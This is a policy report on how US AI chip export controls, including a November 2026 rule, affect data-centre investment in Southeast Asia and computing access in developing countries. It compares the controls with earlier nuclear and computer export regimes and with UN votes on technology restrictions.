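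Foreign cloud companies often charge in dollars, while their customers in developing countries earn local currency. A dollar cost about 460 Nigerian naira in June 2023 and more than 1,500 by the end of 2024. A Nigerian start-up with a $1,000 monthly bill therefore had to pay more than three times as many naira for the same service. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions an African initiative that sets prices in local currencies to help with this problem. A local data centre that has borrowed dollars to buy chips would still find it hard to keep such prices stable.

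Finally, a foreign company or government can cut off a rented service. The United Nations panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and says countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for autonomy and national security. A government also has more power to regulate AI when the chips are on its territory. It could, for example, require an audit before anyone trains a model there. But a small country that did so alone might lose the business, since developers can train their models elsewhere.

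A country can host a data centre without controlling it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish where the chips are, which country's companies own the data centre, and which country's companies supply the chips. In their census, American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. A government that hosts an American-operated site can inspect and tax it, but the US government can still give orders to the operator.

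Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise customers more control. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It concluded that they can increase domestic control over data and equipment but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers.

### Is it better to host AI or to use it?

Most countries may gain more from using AI than from owning the chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A clinic can benefit from an accurate AI diagnosis even if the computer running the system is in another country. The money for one large data centre could instead pay for internet connections, training and software in thousands of clinics and schools.

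The UN panel gives an example from India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved thousands of patients from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. A program that reads eye scans also needs far less computing power than a large chatbot.

Data centres create few jobs for their cost. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them, yet a local technology association counted only about 15,000 direct jobs in the state's industry in 2018, and estimated a total of more than 45,000 once wider effects were included. Operators also pay taxes, but data centres need a great deal of electricity and often water. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all paused new construction at times to relieve their power grids. Where homes and factories already suffer power cuts, a data centre could leave other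 users worse off unless the country also builds more power stations.

This argument is strongest for small, poor countries, but it holds only if they can afford to rent. The cloud trade figures suggest that many cannot, at least on a large scale. Widespread use of AI also requires a steady supply of computing power and makes interruptions more damaging. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, may not be able to manage without it for a week.

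Hosting makes more sense in countries such as Brazil and India, where many customers can share the cost and the government has enough staff to supervise the operators. Even there, complete independence is unrealistic because of the chip supply chain. The American think tank Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its most serious dependencies, uses several suppliers and makes it easy to move work between them.

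For a smaller country, this could mean keeping a few servers at home for medical records and essential public services, and renting the rest from at least two foreign companies. The local servers would cost more per hour of use if they often stood idle. But they could keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, as long as the country had the software and staff to operate them without that supplier's help.

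## What have the controls done to access and investment?

American chip controls contributed to Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Chinese companies that could no longer freely import the most powerful AI chips rented them abroad instead, often in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The November 2026 rule closes most of this route, putting those data centres at risk. Several years of investment figures document the boom, but the rule is only weeks old, so the evidence on its effects is limited to forecasts and press reports of paused shipments and loans.

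### How Chinese demand reached Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026. That is more than a fifth of all the AI computing power China can use. The institute expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

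The French investment bank Natixis estimates that Southeast Asia has about two-thirds of this rented capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The Thaiger cites the institute's forecast that the share will reach about 75% by the end of 2026. All these figures are rough, and the institute campaigns for tighter limits on the trade.

Rent from Chinese companies helped finance new data centres through co-location, in which a company puts its own servers in a data centre that someone else owns. Natixis estimates that 84% of the region's data centres work this way. A developer with a large tenant can borrow against the expected rent. Since 2023, banks have lent US$48 billion to Southeast Asian data centres through syndicated loans, which several banks share. A Chinese tenant could therefore help pay for a building owned by a Malaysian conglomerate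 or an American private equity fund.

In August 2026, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) described Chinese companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The table shows the size of the boom by then. Malaysia's investment figure comes from The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and its project count from The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The Thai figures come from The Thaiger. Indonesia's investment figure comes from The Jakarta Post, and the Indonesian company's plans from The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN races to attract data-centre investment as spending nears US$30bn*. The Chinese shares are Natixis estimates.

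| Country | Investment | Data centres | Capacity linked to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) approved, January–September 2026 | 117 approved, of which 55 are operating | More than 45% |
| Thailand | 913 billion baht approved in May 2026, for three projects | More than 60 operating, about 30 under construction | More than 45% |
| Indonesia | Rp 195.7 trillion (US$10.7 billion) invested, January–September 2026, in a category that is mostly data centres | One company, DCI Indonesia, is expanding from 83 to 1,000 megawatts | No separate estimate |

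Approved investment is not always spent, and some of the planned data centres might never have opened even without the new rule. Malaysia's 117 projects could need 23,500 megawatts of electricity, about four times the capacity now running in all five countries on the November list. Some developers also reserved more power than they were sure to use. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators booked electricity early to lock in the price and kept half the capacity for Chinese clients.

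### How much of the boom depended on China?

Natixis estimates that 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a known Chinese tenant or a China-linked owner. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. For Malaysia alone, analysts' estimates range from 30% to 45%, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*.

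Industry and government sources gave The Straits Times a much higher figure for Johor, estimating that ByteDance leases about 90% of computing capacity there. But a source familiar with DayOne, one of the region's biggest operators, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of its bookings and used ordinary processors there, not AI chips. Both accounts could be right if ByteDance rents most of the AI chips in Johor and other customers fill much of the remaining space.

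Chinese demand was only one cause of the boom. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of power, and Malaysia offered cheaper electricity and tax breaks (ServerNews, *По бумагам всё чисто*). American companies have been building in Malaysia too. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China. There is no good estimate of how much smaller the boom would have been if Chinese companies could have bought their chips at home.

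Malaysia has still gained from data centres. ServerNews reports that their direct contribution to the economy was due to grow from RM900 million in 2021 to RM14.1 billion in 2025, roughly 0.7% of national output. Malaysian builders won a record RM18.2 billion of data-centre contracts in 2026.

The prospect of controls, which the press had reported since July 2025, did not stop investors. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia's approved investment rose by 21%, and Thailand's approved foreign investment rose by 64%, about two-thirds of it in digital infrastructure, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in Business Today.

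### What has happened since the rule

The largest reported effect so far is Nvidia's hold on server deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* notes that it is unclear whether the hold is temporary. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, citing the Financial Times, quotes a cloud executive who described "sheer chaos" in the region because nobody knew how to apply for a licence, although the 90-day period for existing Chinese customers had already begun.

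Chinese customers have started to withdraw. The AI developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips intended for an Indonesian data centre and suspended talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. On 24 November, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The Institute for Progress had estimated that Megaspeed was renting about 86,000 AI chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers.

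Banks have also become more cautious. Some reportedly stopped about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company that planned to supply ByteDance. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his bank had paused new deals and expected to wait three to six months for clearer rules.

Much of this debt would be hard to repay if a data centre lost a tenant. Natixis cites a cost model in which a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, bought mostly with borrowed money, must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a customer using 30% of such a cluster left, the owner would lose money even with every other chip in use. Southeast Asian banks made at least 31% of the region's syndicated data-centre loans, so they would bear part of the loss. But data centres make up only an estimated 3–5% of lending at Singapore's three biggest banks. Natixis therefore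 expects lending to the industry to slow but does not expect the losses to threaten the banks.

Some delays since November have causes other than the rule. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid have both paused plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk postponed raising US$1.5 billion in Singapore. Natixis links DayOne's delay to poor market conditions. Investors also had reason to be nervous that month because Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned four days before BIS announced the rule and returned on 23 November.

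In The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), Maxwell Abbott of the Singapore advisory firm Meriwether says Indonesia may find it harder than its neighbours to keep investors' money, because they already doubted whether its regulations and infrastructure could support large, long-term projects. Abbott thought the damage might be limited if Broadcom and Intel could supply chips instead of Nvidia. But the controls depend on a chip's performance, not its maker, so those companies' most powerful chips would need licences too.

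### Forecasts for Malaysia

The Malaysian bank CIMB has produced the most specific forecast. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in CIMB's worst case, Malaysia's economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027 because data-centre operations would be disrupted for six months and 25% of the capacity now under construction would be postponed. If growth would otherwise have been 5%, it would be about 4.8%, a loss of around RM4 billion.

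That is small for an industry that accounts for more than a third of Malaysia's approved investment, partly because chips and servers are mostly imported. Buying them counts as investment in Malaysia but also as an import, so cancelling a purchase reduces the country's output only slightly. The effect on Johor, which has about 60% of the data centres, would be larger than the national figure.

The result could also be worse than CIMB's worst case. CIMB assumed that capacity would be postponed, not cancelled, but the former project manager who spoke to The Straits Times thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never open. CIMB also published its forecast on 19 November, a week before the reports that Nvidia had stopped deliveries.

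Other analysts expect American companies to limit the damage. The Malaysian bank Kenanga thinks builders will notice little change because their clients are mostly Google, Amazon and Microsoft. RHB, another Malaysian bank, expected most chip orders for data centres under construction to survive the next six to twelve months, though it too wrote before the halt in deliveries. But companies with American headquarters accounted for only about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of electricity that data centres in Malaysia had contracted by June, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. American tenants would have to expand a great deal to replace the Chinese ones.

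### A tax on American data centres abroad

President Trump may discourage American technology companies from building AI data centres in other countries. On 20 November he said companies that do so would face "a tremendous tax", because China would otherwise take the data centres over. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials.

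This threat conflicts with the November 2026 rule, which makes it easier for American-owned companies than for any others to build in Malaysia or Brazil. A high tax would remove much of that advantage. Malaysia could then lose Chinese tenants because of the rule and American ones because of the tax.

Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centres would also frustrate the hopes of some Malaysian analysts. Kenanga expected American companies to build more in Malaysia if growing opposition prevented them from expanding at home. By 20 November, American voters had backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The same article notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress, and that Trump did not say what authority he would use. The tax is only a threat for now, but a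 company deciding where to spend billions of dollars over ten years may still take it into account.

### How long do licences take?

Export licensing records are normally confidential. There appear to be no public figures on how long BIS has taken to decide applications to export AI chips to Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the other countries its controls have covered since 2023, or on how many it has refused. BIS presumes approval for most of these applications, but that presumption does not require it to decide by a particular date.

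BIS took an average of 38 days to process licence applications of all kinds in 2023. By August 2025 officials were describing the backlog as the worst in more than 30 years, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* attributes partly to staff cuts. The five-country requirement will add many more applications.

More is known about China, because in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish the records. By May 2026 Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia said the process took more than half a year. BIS has far more reason to be wary of sales to China than to Brazil or Malaysia, so Chinese waiting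 times may not be a good guide to waits in those countries.

There is one report of refusals in Southeast Asia. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) says BIS turned down applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Eastland and Ford do not mention these refusals in their account of the records. Even if the report is right, the applicants were Chinese, so the refusals do not show how BIS would treat a Thai bank or an Indonesian university.

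A long wait for a licence costs a company money even if BIS eventually approves it. Newer chips come out every year or two, so if a company expects to earn money from a chip for four years before it becomes outdated, a six-month wait uses up an eighth of that time. Meanwhile, the company may be paying for an empty building and the power it has reserved.

### Local companies, universities and public bodies

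The cost of complying with the rule is also unknown. The Brazilian software association ABES says that licences could raise costs and hold back investment, and that monthly reports will add expense even to licence-free sales to American-owned companies. Exame notes that neither ABES nor the government has given a figure for these costs. Applications probably burden small buyers most, because applying for eight chips may take nearly as much staff time as applying for 8,000.

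Small buyers in the five countries are in one respect worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each buyer acquire about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Holland & Knight confirm that the November rule abolished this allowance, so a Brazilian university that wants a single server with eight H100s generally needs a licence.

American ownership makes chips easier to buy, and it may also help a company find space for its servers. Singapore's government rations new data-centre capacity, and the American operator Digital Realty is choosing tenants for a 50-megawatt site there. Its Asia-Pacific head, Serene Nah, told The Business Times that it might favour companies that can import chips more easily under the new rules. A Singaporean AI company could therefore lose a place to an American rival before applying for a licence.

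People in the region have worried about researchers' access to chips since the 2025 draft. In Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*, Pathom Indarodom, who runs the Thai technology company SVOA, said that losing Nvidia chips would disrupt AI research and start-ups and push Thai customers to foreign clouds. ABES has raised a similar concern about Brazilian universities. Neither names a laboratory that has gone without chips, and researchers can still rent them from American cloud companies if they have the money and are allowed to send their data there.

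Brazil's planned government supercomputer will be an early test of how the controls affect access. The project is intended partly to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing power. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, a public research institute, is to run it on a budget of about R$1 billion, and it may need thousands of AI chips. Queiroz explains that the American rule does not suspend the project, but does not distinguish between public and private buyers. The government could therefore fund the machine and choose a supplier, and then have to wait for BIS approval.

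### Do the rules affect the poorest countries?

American licensing has so far made little direct difference to most of the poorest countries. There are no reliable figures for how many AI chips each of them buys. Customs statistics usually group AI servers with other computers, and Nvidia's sales records, as in Singapore's case, do not show where the chips end up.

Given the price of chips, Malawi was never likely to reach the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. At $30,000 each, the 50,000 H100s in a middle-tier country's cap would have cost $1.5 billion, or about 14% of Malawi's annual GDP. Even the 1,700 chips that each buyer could have ordered annually without a licence would have cost about $50 million. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, Megaspeed's estimated rentals alone are well above one country's cap.

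Ordinary sales to most African countries still need no licence, but sales to some of the world's poorest countries do. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea and Haiti among the arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. Few organisations there could afford an H100 server, but even a hospital in Kinshasa with a donor willing to pay for one would probably be unable to get it.

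The worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies could matter more in the long run. Malaysia built its data centre industry partly by signing large Chinese tenants before it had much demand of its own. A data centre in Kenya can still buy American chips without a country licence, but its supplier would need permission if the centre planned to rent more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. Kenya might not have attracted such tenants anyway, since its power supply and connections are weaker than Johor's. If it could have attracted them, the rule has closed off one way to pay for a data centre that local customers cannot yet support.

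### Which figures would show the rule's effect?

The most useful evidence would be licensing records that show, for each country, how many applications BIS received, how long it took to decide and how many it refused, with universities and local companies counted separately from Chinese-owned buyers. Congress has already published such records for China and could do the same for Malaysia or Brazil.

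To track investment, Natixis suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, AI chip rental prices, cancelled leases, and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. A fall in imports alone would not show that the rule was responsible, because some analysts already expected AI spending to slow in 2027. Comparing Malaysia and Thailand with the Philippines, which is not on the list, would help separate the two causes, as would comparing American-owned and local operators in the same country.

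The first useful evidence may come after 17 February 2027, when data centres that already serve large Chinese customers will need a licence to keep serving them. If BIS has approved few licences by then, operators will have to find new tenants or leave chips idle.

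## What do earlier technology controls on developing countries show?

Officials and scholars in developing countries often compare the chip controls with the nuclear rules of the 1960s and 1970s and with disputes over computers in the 1980s.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material.

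In return, Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members must also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing areas.

Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell any particular item. Britain, speaking also for France and the United States, told a UN committee in 2021 that none of the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons recognises a right to technologies or sensitive materials, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*. At the same meeting, Viet Nam said that all states had a right to technology transfers for peaceful purposes.

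India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their 1978 guidelines called for restraint in selling the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which can be used for both power stations and bombs. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group tightened its terms. Buyers now had to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, and sellers had to control a list of dual-use goods.

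Developing countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced new conditions written by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which few of them belonged. The suppliers had a reasonable case for the conditions, because Iraq had used imported equipment in its weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

Indian governments objected to the treaty itself, arguing that its 1967 cut-off permanently divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". The charge has some support, since all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. The treaty's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). But more than 180 countries accepted the unequal terms, many because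 they feared a neighbour getting nuclear weapons more than they resented the great powers having them.

The suppliers have also made exceptions. In 2008, after American lobbying, they allowed nuclear sales to India even though it had tested weapons and still refused to sign the treaty. A year later, the United Arab Emirates gave up its option to enrich uranium in return for American nuclear cooperation. It now runs four large reactors built by a South Korean company. It gained access to chips in a similar way, by accepting limits that other buyers had not.

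### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is the counterpart to the Nuclear Suppliers Group for conventional weapons and dual-use technology, including computers and electronics. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom members could veto one another's sales, but each Wassenaar member decides for itself which licences to grant.

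Members agree on two lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use goods. A government proposes a change, technical experts negotiate the wording during the year, and the members adopt it at their December meeting if nobody objects. Each government then writes the change into its own law. Members also tell each other about certain sales they have refused, so that a buyer turned away by one cannot easily buy from another.

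The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, most of them European. Only three, Argentina, India and South Africa, belong to the G77. Mexico is also in Wassenaar, but China and the five countries in the November 2026 rule are not. Many non-members use Wassenaar's lists in their export laws, although they had no part in writing the lists.

Some developing countries nevertheless defend export control groups. In the 2021 UN debate, Argentina said that governments had created these groups outside the United Nations because they could not agree inside it. Mexico praised the Wassenaar Arrangement's progress on sensitive goods.

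Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block any change to its control lists, which has made agreement much harder since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States wrote its AI chip controls alone, outside Wassenaar, and then asked a few allies to match them. Joining Wassenaar would therefore give Brazil or Malaysia no say over the American thresholds.

### India's supercomputers

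In the mid-1980s India tried to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray, mainly to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. They refused to allow the sale of the more powerful Cray X-MP that India wanted, but after long negotiations they allowed a smaller, single-processor X-MP for weather forecasting, with limits on its use. It arrived in 1988. Indian accounts usually describe the episode as a refusal. Kuvelkar (2019), in *Supercomputing in India*, says simply that the United States denied the sale.

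By then India had decided to build its own supercomputer. A document from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, attributes the decision to delays in getting the Cray and a belief that India had the talent to do the job. India's National Aerospace Laboratories already had a small parallel computer, the Flosolver, running in December 1986, according to iiab.live's *Supercomputing in India*.

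India's government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and gave it about three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine with a peak speed above one billion calculations a second. A Cray supercomputer relied on a few very fast processors, which India could neither make nor buy. C-DAC instead linked many cheap processors and divided each problem among them, a method called parallel processing.

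C-DAC launched the resulting machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. It used up to 256 transputers, British chips designed to work in groups, and in theory it met its target. On real problems it performed perhaps 100 to 200 million calculations a second, because processors had to wait for data from each other and programmers had to rewrite their software. That was still broadly comparable to the peak speed of the small Cray in Delhi.

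C-DAC kept improving its machines. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) reports that the PARAM 10000 could do 100 billion calculations a second, making it the second-fastest computer in Asia. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad, by the time Cray began selling in India again in the mid-1990s, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*.

India had learned to design, build and program supercomputers, but it did not make their processors. C-DAC moved from transputers to American chips from Intel and Sun Microsystems. Its PARAM Siddhi-AI, installed in 2020, runs on Nvidia chips. Thirty sales in about five years were too few to support a processor industry.

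Ordinary computers had become much faster, which is a simpler explanation for why Washington relaxed its controls than the two offered in India. Many Indians believe that PARAM forced the change. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, suspected another motive and told *Fray over Cray* that the Americans did not want a supercomputer industry to develop in India. In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four tiers for computer exports, an early version of the AI Diffusion Rule, and put India in the third. At first a civilian buyer there needed a licence for a computer rated above 7,000 million operations a second. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 million. It had also risen for Pakistan and China, although neither had built PARAM.

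American supporters of the controls also claimed success. A press report reproduced in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a Cray history website, describes how another sale to India collapsed after the Cold War. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. The controls made India spend time and money but did not stop it from testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. Nobody outside the nuclear programme can say whether the controls slowed it.

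### Brazil's protected computer industry

The US government wanted Brazil to buy American computers, but from the mid-1970s Brazil restricted computer imports, partly to save foreign currency after oil prices rose. It reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian-owned companies and left large computers to foreign manufacturers such as IBM. An October 1984 law extended this "market reserve" for eight years.

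Local companies grew quickly behind these barriers and had about half of Brazil's computer sales by the mid-1980s. They employed thousands of engineers, but many of their personal computers were copies of American designs and used imported chips. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein later found that Brazilian microcomputers improved rapidly but never caught up with the best foreign machines on price and performance. Brazilian businesses therefore paid more for the same performance, and smugglers profited from the gap.

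In September 1985 President Reagan ordered an investigation into Brazil's computer policy under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the US government to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. The dispute escalated in 1987, when Brazil's computer agency refused to license Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system because a Brazilian company offered a similar product. Reagan announced tariffs on $105 million of Brazilian exports. Brazil then passed a law protecting foreign software copyrights and approved a newer version of MS-DOS. The United States suspended the tariffs before collecting any.

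The market reserve survived the dispute and ended in October 1992, the date Brazil's Congress had set in 1984. By then President Fernando Collor, who took office in 1990, was opening the whole economy to imports, and a 1991 law had replaced the reserve with tax incentives for companies that manufactured and did research in Brazil. Many local manufacturers closed or became partners of foreign ones. Those that made equipment for banks did better, because years of high inflation had given Brazilian banks an unusual need for fast transactions. The best known was Itautec, which belonged to the bank Itaú.

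American pressure therefore explains the changes to software policy well, but it only partly explains the end of the reserve. It encouraged Brazilian exporters, who feared tariffs, to turn against the reserve. But Brazilian customers were already tired of paying more for older machines, and the government was short of money after the debt crisis. Even without that pressure, a small industry would have struggled to keep up with advances in personal computers.

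The Brazilian case is a poor precedent for export controls because the United States was trying to open a market, not withhold a product. It is more relevant to disputes about policy space. Brazil gave way on MS-DOS because its exports to the United States were worth far more than its computer industry, and a government that wants to favour local AI companies today could face the same trade-off.

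### How do developing countries vote on export restrictions?

Since 2021 China has sponsored four non-binding UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of goods and know-how that could also help to make weapons. The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) notes with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" to developing countries. It singles out unilateral coercive measures that violate international law and efforts to impose them through non-proliferation groups. It does not mention AI or chips.

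The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) records that the Assembly adopted the first resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before the Assembly does, support rose from 75 votes in 2021 to 102 in 2024. Votes against fell only from 55 to 53, so most of the gain came from countries that had abstained or not voted.

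The 2024 text may have been easier to support than the 2021 version. In 2021, China asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on undue export restrictions. Switzerland said this request wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control groups. The 2024 text asked governments to continue talking and perhaps to write guiding principles.

In 2024 the committee also voted separately on the paragraph about export restrictions and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Those two votes show more about developing countries' views than the total does.

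| Country | Paragraph on export restrictions | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | For | For |
| Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For |
| Chile, Mexico, Philippines | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained |
| Argentina | Against | Against |

All five countries that later came under the November 2026 rule voted for the resolution, though Brazil and Singapore would not endorse its complaint about export restrictions. Brazil had abstained on the whole text in 2021, saying that it supported access to technology but that the sponsors had not included proposals to make the text more balanced. Singapore said it could support the resolution because the text was compatible with non-proliferation groups. None of the five formally sponsored the text with China in 2021 or 2024.

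India's vote is the most surprising, because India had once attacked the kind of group that the paragraph criticised. But by the time of the vote, it had reasons to protect such groups. It had joined Wassenaar in 2017 and two similar groups at about the same time, and China had been blocking its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Most developing countries accept the principle that export controls should not obstruct peaceful technology, but at least 32 of the G77's 134 members did not vote for the resolution in 2024. Argentina and three Pacific island states with close ties to Washington voted against it. Voting for it is also easy, because it does not commit a country to challenging any American rule.

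China now links the resolution directly to AI. The Assembly adopted the fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time, less than three weeks after BIS announced its new rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that AI was widening the technology gap between North and South, and that the vote showed that export control abuse and a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular, according to Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026). Xinhua reported a large majority but gave no figures, so it is unclear whether the new rule changed any country's vote.

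### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

A nuclear reactor can run for 60 years, but computers become outdated much faster. A single H100 can do about 300 times as many calculations a second as the whole PARAM 10000. A country refused a chip today will probably be able to buy something as powerful within a few years, as India could with the Cray. By then its competitors will have better chips, so even a temporary refusal can leave it permanently behind.

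Far fewer companies make AI chips than make nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. C-DAC could get around the American controls because it could buy good processors in Britain. Linking many weaker chips still works, and Chinese companies do it, but a buyer needs the electricity to run the chips and a supplier willing to sell enough of them.

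Chips also have no equivalent of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers access to peaceful nuclear technology. The resolution China sponsored in 2024 urges governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", and Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports similar wording in the latest resolution. But the United States has never undertaken to supply AI chips to anyone, so developing countries cannot accuse it of breaking a promise, as they can over nuclear technology. They also have not given up anything by treaty in return for chips.

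Belfield has proposed such a bargain. An international agency would check that countries regulated the most powerful AI systems and would also promote access to the technology, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. Developing countries could then qualify by meeting published conditions instead of depending on a decision by BIS. But the scheme would build on existing American export controls, so a government that remembers the Nuclear Suppliers Group might ask who could change the conditions after it signed.

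## Who writes the international rules on AI, and what do developing countries ask for?

No treaty gives developing countries a right to AI chips, and most of them have had little part in writing the existing international texts on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, looked at membership in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were party to none of them (the UN has 193 member states).

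Only the seven members of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, were party to all seven initiatives. No other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The experts also left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which has nearly worldwide support. The figure of 118 therefore applies to forums that rich countries mostly run, but those forums have produced the first binding treaty on AI and much of the shared work on testing AI.

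Developing countries have some places in these processes. The details below on the OECD and the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, come from Okolo and Raji, and those on the G7 guests come from Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

| Process | What it has produced | Which developing countries take part? |
|---|---|---|
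| G7 | Principles and a code of conduct for AI developers (2023) | None as members; Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were guests at the 2026 summit |
| OECD | Non-binding AI principles (2019) | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members; others, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay, follow the principles |
| Council of Europe | A binding convention on AI and human rights (2024) | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay joined the negotiations; none had signed by July 2025 |
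| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint work on testing advanced models | Kenya and Singapore were among the ten founding members in 2024 |

A country can follow the OECD's principles without a vote in the OECD, and the G7's guests join its discussions but do not adopt its declarations. Okolo and Raji object to this kind of inclusion, in which developing countries attend from the sidelines or sign agreements others have already drafted.

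### Two resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

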